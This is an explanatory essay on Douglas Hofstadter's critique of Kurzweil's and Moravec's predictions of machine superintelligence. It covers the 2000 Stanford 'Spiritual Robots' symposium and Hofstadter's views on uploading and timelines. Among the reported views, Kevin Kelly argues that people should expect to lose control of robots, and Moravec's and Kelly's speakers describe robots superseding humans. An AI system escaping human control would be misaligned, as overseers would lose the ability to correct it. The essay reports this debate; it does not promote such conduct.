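# Douglas Hofstadter's "good food and dog excrement" critique of Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec

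## What did Hofstadter say, and which books was he talking about?

Douglas Hofstadter's best-known comment on Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec comes from a 2007 interview with Greg Ross for the magazine *American Scientist*. He compared their books to good food blended with dog excrement, and called the books "an intimate mixture of rubbish and good ideas". Kurzweil, an inventor, and Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote popular books predicting that machines would overtake human intelligence within the lifetimes of many of their readers. Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist who has spent most of his career studying how people think, and above all how they make analogies, argued with both men for years.

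The occasion for the interview was Hofstadter's new book, *I Am a Strange Loop*. In a *Physics Today* review of the same title, Landsman (2007) recalled that Hofstadter became famous immediately with his first book, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which won a Pulitzer Prize. Self-reference is central to both books. Hofstadter thinks that a person's sense of being an "I" is an abstract pattern, a feedback loop that arises from the activity of neurons much as the behaviour of an ant colony arises from ants. He also built programs to try out his ideas. He developed one of them, Copycat, with his student Melanie Mitchell to solve small analogy puzzles made of letters. So when he responded to the two futurists, he already believed that minds are patterns and knew from experience how much work it takes to get a machine to do a little thinking. He had also contributed to Kurzweil's first book, *The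 Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990).

In his comment in *American Scientist*, Hofstadter says that some of the ideas in the books are solid and others are crazy, and that a reader will struggle to tell which are which because Kurzweil and Moravec are "smart people; they're not stupid".

Hofstadter's comment is more than an insult because it claims that readers will struggle to separate the good ideas from the rubbish. Readers have easy ways to spot a crank, such as elementary mistakes or obvious ignorance of the field. Kurzweil and Moravec know a great deal about computers and robots, so they don't give these signs, and the reader has to judge each idea separately across several disciplines. But this complaint about the reader's position doesn't refute any particular thesis, and someone could agree with it and still disagree with Hofstadter about which ideas are rubbish. The image is also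 harsher than his literal wording, since nobody can unblend a meal, but a patient reader may still manage to separate ideas that are only "very hard to disentangle".

Hofstadter was talking about the two men's books in general. The most important are Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### Kurzweil's argument

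Kurzweil starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He treats it as the latest part of a longer curve running back through valves and relays to the mechanical calculators of the early twentieth century. To explain the curve, he proposes a law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological progress in general is exponential and carries over from one technology to the next. He attributes this to feedback, in which engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so the time between milestones keeps shrinking. Casti (1999), in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, a joint review of Kurzweil and Moravec for *Nature*, illustrated the acceleration using MIPS (millions of instructions per second), a common measure of computing power. The first MIPS took 90 years to reach, while adding another took only a day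 by 1999.

Kurzweil expected Moore's law itself to run out by about 2020. He thought chips stacked in three dimensions would then take over, followed perhaps by optical, DNA or quantum computing. He has no detailed case for any of these, and his confidence that some replacement will turn up comes from the broader law.

Next he estimates how much computing a brain does. He assumes 100 billion neurons, each with a thousand connections, and 200 calculations a second per connection, which comes to 20 million billion calculations a second. Following the curve, he expects a $1,000 personal computer to reach that figure around 2020.

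A machine as fast as a brain still needs software. In a hostile review for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle asked why more computing power should produce more intelligence. He reported Kurzweil's answer that intelligence consists of finding the right formulas and applying them over and over. Kurzweil grants that brute force is not enough without "the complete set of unifying formulas that underlie intelligence". Evolution needed a few billion years to find them, but he thinks people have made a good start in a few thousand years and will probably finish in a few more decades.

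Kurzweil expects the work to be finished so soon mainly because the brain is a working example that researchers can reverse-engineer. They can slice and digitise preserved brains, scan living ones as the instruments improve, work out what each region does, and build the same principles into software. They would combine these principles with methods computer scientists already had, including neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve a program by imitating natural selection. The machine would still have to learn, as a child does, and Kurzweil allows for a good deal of training after the hardware is ready.

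On this basis, Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029. His criterion is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges conversing with it cannot reliably tell it from a person. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he predicts reports of machines passing by 2019, though not under rigorous conditions, and machines passing routinely by 2029.

After that, Kurzweil expects the distinction between people and machines to start disappearing. He imagines implants that connect brains directly to computers, and microscopic robots in the bloodstream that fight disease and improve memory. He also expects uploading, or copying the detailed structure of a person's brain into a computer so that their mind runs there. He thinks this will come later than reverse-engineering the brain, because a scientist can learn how brains work in general without capturing most of what is peculiar to one brain, but a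 scan meant to preserve a particular person has to capture all of it. Once uploading is possible, a person's survival would depend on keeping backups.

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* puts the completed merger at 2099. By 2005 Kurzweil had adopted the word "singularity" for a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast and deep to foresee, which he dated to 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

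### Moravec's argument

Moravec had reached much the same conclusion more than a decade earlier, starting from robotics. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) took the book's message to be that new forms of life were about to branch off from the old ones, and that Moravec was asking readers to redraw the tree of life to include them.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's power is more ingenious than Kurzweil's. He started with the retina, a small piece of nervous tissue that detects edges and movement, because its job is fairly well understood, while nobody knows what most of the brain is computing. He had written robot vision programs that did the same job, so he could compare them with the retina. The retina performs about a million detections ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each, which makes 1,000 MIPS.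 The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times the size of the retina, so a computer would need about 100 million MIPS to match it, ten times the figure in *Mind Children*. Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

In *Robot*, Moravec predicts four generations of general-purpose robots, with roughly the mental powers of a lizard in 2010, a mouse in 2020, a monkey in 2030 and a human in 2040. Elon University reproduces a headline about his "superhumanism" that also gives the 2040 date. The first generation does only what it is programmed to do. The second learns from reward and punishment, the third rehearses actions in an internal model of the world before trying them, and the fourth reasons abstractly. Moravec expects robots to take over human work and eventually surpass humans.

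Moravec is cheerful about this. Casti's review quotes him calling the robots "children of our minds", and he thinks people should want these heirs to do better than themselves, as parents do with ordinary children. Anyone who doesn't want to be left behind can upload. *Mind Children* describes the operation in a passage that became notorious. A robot surgeon simulates the patient's brain one layer at a time, checks that each simulated layer works, and scoops out the tissue it has replaced, while the patient stays awake. When the skull is empty, the old body dies and the patient wakes in a new one of any style or colour. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books quoted the passage at length and found it horrific.

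Both routes begin with exponential growth in computing. Kurzweil then wants to find out how the brain works and copy its design, while Moravec wants to build robots that can see and move about, and develop them towards human abilities along roughly the path evolution took. In Kurzweil's story, people merge with their machines, so no separate race of successors appears. In Moravec's, the robots are a new line of descent, which humans can join by uploading their minds.

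Their estimates of the brain's computing power also differ, with Kurzweil's about 200 times larger. This hardly matters to either man's argument, because the difference is fewer than eight doublings, or about fifteen years at the pace of Moore's law. An argument of this kind can hold even if its estimate of the brain is very wrong, as long as the growth continues and software keeps up with it.

### How reviewers received the books

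*Robot*, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *When Things Start to Think* (by Neil Gershenfeld of MIT) appeared within a few months of each other. The Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* treated the three books as a resurgence of the idea behind HAL, the thinking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Casti, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, recommended both Kurzweil and Moravec to *Nature*'s readers. He was a little wary of their conclusions, calling living for ever as robots "either a science-fiction nightmare or a utopian fantasy", but he fully accepted their premise. He wrote of the law of accelerating returns that "all empirical evidence currently available supports it completely", and that for anyone who accepted it, the replacement of humans as the leading intellectual force on Earth was imminent. This is a remarkable endorsement for a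 leading scientific journal to publish, since past data on computing speed can fit an exponential curve very well without showing that the curve will continue or that faster computers will be intelligent.

The philosopher Colin McGinn was more critical. In *Hello, HAL*, his review for *The New York Times*, McGinn (1999) ranked Kurzweil's book above Moravec's and Gershenfeld's because it offers "the most bits for your buck". But according to a summary by Tech Monitor, he complained that all three authors relied too much on the Turing test, which he thought a relic of behaviourism. He argued that a machine might behave exactly like a person and have no inner experience, in which case anyone who uploaded their mind to it would cease to exist. He also endorsed Searle's "Chinese room" argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese holds a conversation in it by following rules for shuffling symbols,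 without understanding what is said. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only shuffles symbols, understands nothing either.

Four days after McGinn's review came out, Moravec (1999) replied in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*. He called the Chinese room absurd. The man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work and billions of scratch notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation, and Moravec argued that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols across those notes, not in the man. He also defended his last chapter, which McGinn had called "bizarre and incomprehensible". In it he discusses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's worry that if a mind is whatever one finds by interpreting a physical pattern in the right way, then some interpretation ought to find minds in the jostling particles of a rock. Putnam thought this showed that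 something had gone wrong, but Moravec accepted it and explored what follows.

McGinn and Moravec argued over whether a machine could have a mind, but neither McGinn nor Searle spent much effort on whether anyone could build the machines by the dates given. In a later essay on Moore's law and the fate of humanity, Hofstadter objected that McGinn, for all his scepticism about consciousness, had taken the extraordinary technical claims more or less at face value. Unlike the philosophers, Hofstadter could not dismiss a thinking machine as impossible in principle, because he had argued since 1979 that the self is a pattern. He therefore had to ask whether Kurzweil and Moravec were right about the engineering and the timing.

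In *Science*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot wrote that Kurzweil had his history wrong and his philosophy muddled, which gave her little confidence in his forecasts. But Kurzweil's and Moravec's books were still respectable enough to alarm Hofstadter. He grouped them with Damien Broderick's *The Spike* and Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, remarked on the science-fiction flavour of their subtitles, and said that serious readers would have had little reason to read any of them if the writers had had weaker credentials or the reviews had appeared in less prestigious places. *Scientific American* had made *Robot* an editors' choice. In the spring of 2000, President Clinton presented Kurzweil with the National Medal of Technology for using computers to help disabled people. At about the same time, *Wired* ran a cover article by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who was frightened because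 he had read Kurzweil and Moravec and believed them.

Hofstadter worried, then, that claims this large were becoming widely believed even though the people best placed to check them had not done so. He had already held one public discussion of the subject at Indiana University in 1999. For the next, at Stanford on 1 April 2000, he invited the authors. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* lists Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy among the participants.

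## What happened at the Stanford symposium of April 2000?

The symposium, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", filled the afternoon of Saturday 1 April 2000 and was free and open to the public. Hofstadter organised and moderated it. The four main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland of the University of Michigan, who invented genetic algorithms. Four panellists also gave short talks: Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on nanotechnology, or machinery on the scale of molecules; Kevin Kelly of *Wired*; Frank Drake, a radio astronomer who headed the SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence; and John Koza, who invented genetic programming. The attendee who reported on the day for The Integrity Papers described an overflow crowd of 700 to 800.

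Three days before the symposium, the computer pioneer Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. According to the announcement, the books by Kurzweil and Moravec "are not the works of crackpots", but their scenarios are "surrealistic, science-fiction-like, and often shocking". Hofstadter said something similar in 2007, except that he also credited the two men with some good ideas. The only evidence in the announcement that they aren't crackpots is that leading newspapers and magazines had reviewed their books, often favourably.

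### The earlier symposia

Hofstadter had run similar events in the autumn of 1997, when, as a visiting scholar at Stanford, he organised five public symposia on the question "Are Computers Approaching Human-Level Creativity?" Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia* gives the programme for the first four, which covered chess and go, language and literature, musical composition, and humour. Each set admirers of particular programs against critics. The computer scientist Monroe Newborn, who argued that chess programs such as Deep Blue think, appeared with Eliot Hearst, a psychologist and former captain of the US Chess Olympic team who had written critically about computer chess. The comedian Steve Martin was due to appear with the developer of a program that made up puns. The last symposium, which survives on video as Hofstadter's *The Big Picture Part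 1* (1997), addressed the title question.

The next event, "Intelligent Machines: The End of Humanity?", was held at Indiana University on 6 March 1999. The Los Angeles Times named Rob Kling, a professor of information science there, as the organiser. The programme, which appears in the mailing-list digest *12.0431 millennarian dooms* (Kambouris, Meister and Witmer, 1999), lists Hofstadter for the welcome and introduction, the philosopher J. Michael Dunn as moderator, and Kling as a panellist. Hofstadter may still have thought of the event as partly his own, since The Integrity Papers' reporter understood the Stanford event to be the second in a sequence.

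The Indiana announcement invited people to consider whether the forecasts were a cause for profound concern or merely what happens when "silly science-fiction-addicted minds" splice sloppy and wishful thinking into "an incoherent goulash". The text is unsigned, so Hofstadter may not have written it, but somebody at Indiana was comparing these ideas to a badly mixed dish eight years before his remark to *American Scientist*.

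Kling himself objected on economic grounds. He asked whether superintelligent machines would grow, spring up or come from companies, and complained that Kurzweil and Moravec were very good at avoiding the question. Manufacturers wanted robot arms and narrow expert systems, and he saw little demand for a machine that could do everything.

### Whom Hofstadter invited

Hofstadter told the Stanford audience that he had stacked the panel, and people who heard him disagreed about what he meant. One member of a mailing list for technological optimists thought he had left out the anti-technology movement, leaving Joy to represent it alone. Linksvayer (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, replied that Hofstadter had left out people who think only a living brain can be intelligent, and that someone can hold this view without being against technology. The Integrity Papers' account supports Linksvayer,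 since its author recalled that Hofstadter did not want a debate on whether a machine could be conscious.

Hofstadter chose no one who shared Searle's view, so the panel could spend the afternoon on whether anyone could build these machines by the predicted dates, a question the philosophers had mostly skipped. Since everyone on the stage accepted that a machine might think, a sceptic had to challenge the engineering or the dates.

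But the philosophers' question affects whether the future described in the books is worth wanting. If Searle is right, a person who uploads has died, and a world of "spiritual" robots might contain no one to enjoy it. Stanford's philosophy department was one of the sponsors, yet the panel had no philosopher. It also had no neuroscientist, although Kurzweil's plan for machine intelligence relies on reverse-engineering the brain, and no economist to take up Kling's question.

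Dr. Dobb's, a publisher for programmers, put a recording online in instalments that June, according to a message Tripathi (2000) sent to another mailing list, *14.0069 spiritual robots replace us?*. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* called the event "the best debate on machine intelligence seen in academia in years", though one of the speakers, Merkle, was affiliated with Foresight. Transcripts exist of Kelly's and Moravec's talks, but the written evidence for the other speakers comes mostly from Linksvayer and The Integrity Papers' reporter, whose sympathies differed. Linksvayer thought Joy a scaremonger, while the other reporter thought him "a most sensible scientist".

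### How soon could anyone build a thinking machine?

Kurzweil talked about exponential growth in computing speed, then said that something like Moore's law also applies to software. His forecast depends on this, and Holland asked him about it later. According to Linksvayer, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools in support. Such tools help programmers write a program they already know how to design, but nobody knew how to design a mind.

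Holland thought that people understood very little about intelligence and would not get far without much better theory. He compared the problem to fusion power, which researchers had worked on for five decades and spent billions of dollars on. The reward for success would be enormous, but they had not got very far, and Holland blamed the lack of good enough theory.

The comparison with fusion is a good reply to Kurzweil's hope of copying the brain. The sun is a working example of fusion, yet studying it has not been enough to produce a working power station. The comparison is weaker as evidence that AI is held back by a lack of theory. Physicists know why atomic nuclei fuse, and much of their trouble has been in confining the hot gas for long enough, which is partly an engineering problem. Theory doesn't always have to come first, either. Evolution produced intelligence without a theory of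 it, and Holland's own genetic algorithms find solutions that no programmer has worked out.

Koza had tried something like this with genetic programming, in which a computer starts with a population of random programs, tests each on some task, and breeds the better ones by swapping pieces of their code. After many generations a good program may appear. Nobody has to know in advance how it will work, but the computer first has to run a huge number of programs that fail. Koza said that evolving a program to do some tiny piece of human thinking or perception, perhaps equivalent to one second of brain activity, took about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary PC. The figure comes from Linksvayer, who admitted he was fuzzy on the details.

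A million billion operations was a lot in 2000, but Kurzweil estimated that a whole brain does more than that every second. If the two men's operations are comparable, the $1,000 computer that Kurzweil expected by about 2020 would finish Koza's task in a twentieth of a second. Koza's estimate is a serious obstacle only if the number of operations rises much faster than the size of the task. Evolving an hour's worth of thinking might take 3,600 times as many operations as evolving a second's worth, or it might take so many more that no computer could ever do it.

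Kurzweil used his speech-recognition software to point out that once a program has learned to do something, anyone can copy it. Linksvayer thought this made the effort of learning mostly irrelevant. Copying does give machines a big advantage over people, since every child has to learn to talk from the beginning. But the first program still has to learn, and Koza was estimating the effort that takes. Copying affects how fast an ability spreads but has little effect on when it first appears.

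The disagreement was best tested when Kurzweil and Moravec were asked whether people who knew how to create machine intelligence in a hundred years could run it on a computer from 2000. Both men seemed to think not, because the computers of the day had too little storage and power. Linksvayer accepted the point about storage but couldn't see why a slow computer wouldn't just think slowly. If he was right, a computer with enough storage was already fast enough to think, however slowly, and what researchers lacked was the knowledge of what to run on it, as Holland had argued. In practice speed matters more than this suggests, because researchers who must wait years for each result will learn little from their experiments.

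### Should anyone stop it?

Joy was more interested in what would happen if Kurzweil and Moravec's predicted dates were right than in whether they were. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to the day he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species.

At Stanford, Joy talked a good deal about disease. He expected that people would soon be able to engineer extremely virulent pathogens in their basements, and that only a few of the world's millions of disturbed or malicious people could cause a catastrophe. He also feared self-reproducing machines, which would have no values to restrain them and might do things their designers never intended. Linksvayer believed Joy had put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent.

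Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies. He gave few details, but pointed to arms-control treaties and their verification systems as a model, and mentioned once that strict liability might deter companies. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, he compared the problem to nuclear weapons in a taped interview that year, saying "we wouldn't want everyone to have a nuclear weapon in their garage".

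Moravec set aside much of his prepared talk to answer Joy. He agreed that these technologies need no special materials and that people can develop them on a small scale. Joy took this as the reason to give them up, but Moravec concluded that the chance of stopping them was "essentially zero", especially since any company that improved a process even slightly would grow at its competitors' expense. Moravec's argument is the stronger one on treaties, because inspectors can look for a uranium plant but would have a much harder time finding a basement laboratory. However, it does not make the danger Joy described any smaller.

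He therefore needed a second argument, that societies develop defences much as organisms developed immune systems. Dynamite is everywhere and anyone can learn to make a fertiliser bomb, yet civilisation has survived both. If somebody released an engineered disease, a thousand times as many people would work on countermeasures as had created it. Moravec granted that there might be "considerable damage" first. His comparison is weak because a disease, unlike a bomb, keeps spreading from person to person while the defenders work. The immune system analogy would also not have reassured Joy, since an immune system can save a species while a great many of its members die.

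Merkle proposed a technical safeguard called the broadcast architecture. Molecular machines would have to receive the instructions for copying themselves from outside, instead of carrying a full set as a living cell does in its DNA. Without the signal, a runaway machine could not keep reproducing. Linksvayer, who was on Merkle's side, still thought someone might broadcast bad instructions. A larger difficulty is that only builders who want to be safe would adopt the design, and Joy was worried about the others.

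Merkle's other argument, as The Integrity Papers' reporter paraphrased it, was that somebody with a worse outlook might develop nanotechnology first. Joy asked him whether the technology was mainly offensive or defensive, and the reporter thought Merkle fudged his reply. The question matters because developing it first is worthwhile only if the winner can then protect everyone else.

Kurzweil mocked Joy by reading an invented press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software. Within half an hour, Kurzweil had conceded that completely unrestrained development was probably naive. He still rejected relinquishment. That October, in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

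The panelists split differently on the two questions. Koza doubted that machine intelligence was close, but he supported Joy. These positions were consistent, because a home-made plague requires no thinking machines. For the same reason, much of the argument about danger could not settle whether Kurzweil and Moravec were right about artificial intelligence.

### Kelly's answer, and Hofstadter's question

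Kelly was the only speaker who set out to answer the question in the symposium's title. In *Spiritual Robots*, Kelly (2000) took the question's six key words in reverse order, spending about a minute on each, and finished with "a two-word answer: no way".

Kelly's main reason came from biology. He said one species very rarely replaces another. New species usually fit in among the existing ones, which is why there are now about two million, and comets or internal troubles cause most extinctions. He thought technologies behave the same way, and that people tend to keep the old ones. He then held up a pocket calculator. It was better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, but nobody felt threatened because it was such a different kind of mind. He expected people to build millions of kinds of intelligence, each with its own speciality, and compared meeting them to making contact with extraterrestrials.

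Kelly undermined this a few minutes later. He guessed that technology tends towards doing whatever humans do, and said that people would have many competitors. A million specialized machines that together did everything people do could displace people as thoroughly as one all-purpose robot. Kelly thought this would free people to do whatever they liked. In his later written version, he dealt with the difficulty by denying that robots would be able, or even want, to do everything humans do, but he gave little argument for this beyond saying that people would build robots mostly for jobs that humans didn't want.

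He was closer to Moravec on control. He liked the idea of robots as "mind children", and said that parents who never let their children go would be cruel. He thought people should train robots to be good citizens and expect to lose control of them. He saw Joy's fear as a sign that the technology was powerful, because he believed that a technology's power is proportional to its "out-of-controlness". Drake spoke next and mostly described progress in the search for extraterrestrial signals.

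Kelly also predicted a century-long identity crisis, in which people would keep asking what a human is. The Integrity Papers' reporter took Hofstadter's real question to be a similar one: "Who will be 'we' in '93?" The year could be 2093, 2493 or any other that rhymed. In the symposium's title, humans and robots are separate groups, and one may replace the other. Hofstadter was asking whether people in a later century might count some of the machines among themselves, which his view of the self as a pattern allowed.

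Hofstadter had told the audience at the start that he had organised the symposium for selfish reasons, because he was looking for a theory that would make sense of scientific discoveries and human experience together. As the crowd thinned out, a reporter from The Integrity Papers asked whether he had found any sign of one. He said he had heard nothing new that day that pointed towards it, but he was still hopeful and still searching.

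## Which ideas did he accept, which did he reject, and are his reasons good?

Hofstadter did not go through Kurzweil's and Moravec's ideas one by one in *American Scientist*, but he said enough elsewhere for a reader to sort most of them into accepted and rejected. In his essay "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", he mainly complained that serious people were not challenging extraordinary claims. In May 2006 he spoke after Kurzweil at the one-day Singularity Summit at Stanford. One audience member, in the blog post *Is the singularity near?*, counted him among the less hostile sceptics and thought his best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion.

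He gave his reasons most fully in a September 2007 interview with an Israeli online magazine. The English version is Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder (2008), *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter, following "I am a Strange Loop"*.

### What he shared with Kurzweil

Hofstadter uses the word "soul" for a person's inner life, without any religious meaning. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that if a soul is a pattern, it can exist in different media, and that wherever the pattern exists in fine enough detail, it is the soul itself. He disliked the phrase "mere simulation", which reminded him of Searle. He saw the difference between simulating a complicated thing and being one as a matter of degree.

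Hofstadter applied this to the dead. He thought that someone who has shared a life with another person for many years carries a rough copy of them, and that people who love Chopin's music carry a much smaller piece of Chopin. He compared this to translation. If Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* disappeared completely in Russian and only a good English version remained, he thought the poem would have survived.

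Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, calls himself a "patternist" for much the same reason. The particles in his body change within weeks, but the pattern they make continues. So the two men agree that an uploaded mind could be a person. They differ a little over what counts as a successful upload. Kurzweil would give the upload a personal Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from the original person. Hofstadter thinks an upload that fooled the judge might still be a poor translation.

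He also supposed that machine intelligence would arrive eventually, though he wasn't sure, and he hoped it wouldn't happen in his lifetime. He still disagreed with Kurzweil about when and how it would arrive, and whether anyone should want it.

### When would it happen?

Hofstadter told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that Kurzweil's world was "centuries, at least" away, but he said both before and after this that he didn't know. His main reason was his own work. The programs he designed with his doctoral students were so inflexible that they made him laugh, and they reminded him how subtle the mind is.

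Kurzweil often met colleagues who thought understanding the brain would take a century or more, and he replied that they were assuming the current pace would continue. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claims that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that a century's worth of progress at the 2001 rate would take 25 years. By the same calculation, three centuries' worth would take a little over forty. So he and Hofstadter could agree on how much work remained and still disagree by more than two hundred years about when it would be finished.

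The remaining disagreement is whether research on the mind speeds up as computing does. Kurzweil's favourite precedent is the Human Genome Project. Critics had calculated that reading the genome would take thousands of years at the speeds available when it began, but the researchers finished slightly ahead of their fifteen-year schedule. However, they knew from the start what they had to do, and mostly needed faster machines. Nobody had a comparable procedure for finding out how people think, as Holland complained at Stanford.

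In his chapter of replies to critics, part of which Alan reprints in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, Kurzweil compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. He says that nobody can predict which project or company will succeed either, but the overall power of information technology follows a smooth curve. This is a good defence of forecasts about computing speed, because thousands of separate improvements contribute to it. But a theory of how minds work might depend on a few discoveries, which are harder to predict, like the paths of single molecules.

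Kurzweil answers Hofstadter by name on a related question, whether human brains can understand themselves. Hofstadter had once mused that they might, by an accident of fate, be too weak to do so, as a giraffe's brain obviously is. Kurzweil replies that people can build models that contain other models, without limit, and can use computers to handle the ones too large for anyone to hold in mind. He grants that Hofstadter would be right if people had only their unaided minds.

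This answers the point about the giraffe, but it doesn't show that the work will be quick. Kurzweil's best examples are a program that can pick out one speaker from background noise and a simulation of part of the cerebellum that learned to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye. He admits that scientists understand the cerebral cortex, which does most conscious thinking, less well than any other part of the brain. Hofstadter had spent decades studying that kind of thinking, so he had good reason to be unimpressed by progress on hearing and reflexes.

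His experience still doesn't support a figure of centuries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar guess in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the problem with it in a comment. He argued that a problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, however close the solution is. When aeroplanes were five years off, they still looked fifty years off or impossible. Yudkowsky also thought Moore's law was no use for predicting when AI would arrive.

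If Yudkowsky is right, Hofstadter should have stopped at "I don't know". That would have been enough to challenge Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, since naming a year takes more evidence than doubting it. By adding "centuries, at least", Hofstadter made his own forecast with less evidence than Kurzweil had. He later gave up that forecast, as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records.

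### The $1,000 computer

In *American Scientist*, Hofstadter singled out one of Kurzweil's forecasts, and anyone can check whether it is one of the crazy ideas. As Hofstadter described it, a machine would pass the Turing test in 2029, and 10 to 15 years later $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all of humanity has.

Kurzweil counts ten billion human brains, which is about 2³³, so the computing power that $1,000 buys must double 33 times to go from matching one brain to matching all of them. If $1,000 buys one brain's worth in 2029, these doublings have to fit into 120 to 180 months. That requires a doubling every 3.6 to 5.5 months, which is far faster than Moore's law.

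But 2029 is Kurzweil's date for the software. He expected the hardware for one brain to cost $1,000 by about 2020, and starting there gives the price 19 to 24 years to fall. It then has to halve every seven to nine months. Kurzweil's own dates vary from one work to another:

| Dates used | What $1,000 buys at the start | When it buys all humanity | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter's description, counted from 2029 | One brain, 2029 | 2039–2044 | 3.6–5.5 months |
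| Hofstadter's description, counted from 2020 | One brain, 2020 | 2039–2044 | 7–9 months |
| Kurzweil, 2001, from his formula | One brain, 2023 | 2049 | About 9 months |
| Kurzweil, 2001, in round numbers | One brain, 2020 | 2050 | About 11 months |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Ten brains, early 2030s | Mid-2040s | 5–6 months |

Hofstadter therefore described the forecast fairly, though his dates are a little early. The last row is surprising because Kurzweil says in the 2005 book that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year, yet his dates there require it to double about twice a year. His explanation is that the growth itself speeds up. In the 2001 essay he says the doubling time was three years in the early twentieth century, two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and about one year by 2001. His formula would bring it down to eleven months in 2023 and eight in 2049.

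Even that isn't fast enough for the 2005 dates. Kurzweil adds that specialised chips and spare computers on the Internet might multiply the early-2030s figure by a thousand. If he includes them in the starting figure but not in the final one, the price needs to halve only every seven to nine months, but then the two figures aren't comparable.

All this matters less than it seems to, because a reader who accepts that the growth will continue can move Kurzweil's date by decades but not easily by centuries. If the price of computing halved every year from 2020, $1,000 would buy all humanity's computing power in 2053. If it halved every two years, the date would be 2086. Moving the date by centuries would require the growth to stop or computing power to be the wrong thing to measure.

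Hofstadter's own objection was about what $1,000 could mean once machines had superseded humanity, not about the arithmetic. Kurzweil could answer that the dollars are only a unit, and he does calculate elsewhere how much computing a kilogram of matter could do, without using prices. But the objection also challenges the forecast itself. In Kurzweil's account, computing gets cheaper partly because people keep spending more on it, and he extends the curve into a world where people may no longer be the buyers. Machines might invest much faster than people do, or stop caring about cheap computers altogether, and he can't tell which from his curve for the twentieth century.

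### Could anyone copy a mind without understanding it?

Hofstadter told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that in Kurzweil's vision nobody would need to understand the mind to copy one. Trillions of tiny robots, or nanobots, would swim through the brain's blood vessels and report how its neurons were wired. A computer would run the resulting table of data, "and presto", the person would exist in electronic form. Hofstadter found it ironic that this would make cognitive science and AI unnecessary.

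Hofstadter couldn't object to the copy in principle, because he had once imagined one himself. In "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", from *The Mind's I*, a huge book records the details of Einstein's brain, and a person works through its pages by hand to produce Einstein's side of a conversation.

His description of Kurzweil's plan is wrong, however. Kurzweil says that copying a brain without understanding it is possible in theory but "unlikely to work" in practice. A scan would produce an enormous amount of detail, and researchers would need to know what they could leave out. They might have to record the position or shape of particular molecules, or the overall level of a chemical might be enough. Kurzweil thinks they could confirm their choice only by first building a working simulation of human intelligence, which he expects by 2029. He expects successful uploading at the end of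 the 2030s.

He also thinks copying a whole brain at once will matter less than a gradual change, in which people add artificial parts to their brains until those parts do nearly all the thinking. They would never quite notice a transfer.

Hofstadter's objection therefore fails against the 2005 book. But if scientists have to understand the brain before they can copy it, nanobots do not avoid the difficulty Hofstadter cared about most.

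### Would an uploaded mind go mad?

Hofstadter's next worry was that a soul by itself would go crazy, because it needs a vastly complex world and the company of many other souls. This follows naturally from his view that each person's self lives partly in other people.

Kurzweil had already agreed that an uploaded mind will need a body, because so much human thought is about physical needs and desires. He says the body could be a physical one built by nanotechnology or a virtual one in a realistic virtual world. He thinks a virtual world needn't be second-rate, and points out that nobody feels their voice is unreal on the telephone.

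Hofstadter knew about these virtual worlds, and in the same answer he conceded that Kurzweil saw no problem here. The remaining question is how much computing a rich world would need beyond what Kurzweil estimates for a brain. The extra amount might be small, because many minds could share one world and a computer would have to fill in only the details they might notice. Hofstadter gave no reason to think it would be too great.

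### Was Kurzweil just afraid of dying?

Hofstadter told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that Kurzweil was terrified of his own mortality and that his desperate hopes seriously clouded his scientific objectivity. He was also touched by how fiercely Kurzweil longed to avoid death.

Kurzweil is open about wanting to live. He calls disease and death at any age a calamity, and Aaronson mentions that Kurzweil takes hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chances of lasting until the singularity. But in *The Singularity*, a piece for the website Edge, Kurzweil traces his interest in the future to his work as an inventor. He says most inventions fail because they reach the market at the wrong time, so he began to study trends. His wish to live and his work as an inventor could both have contributed to this interest.

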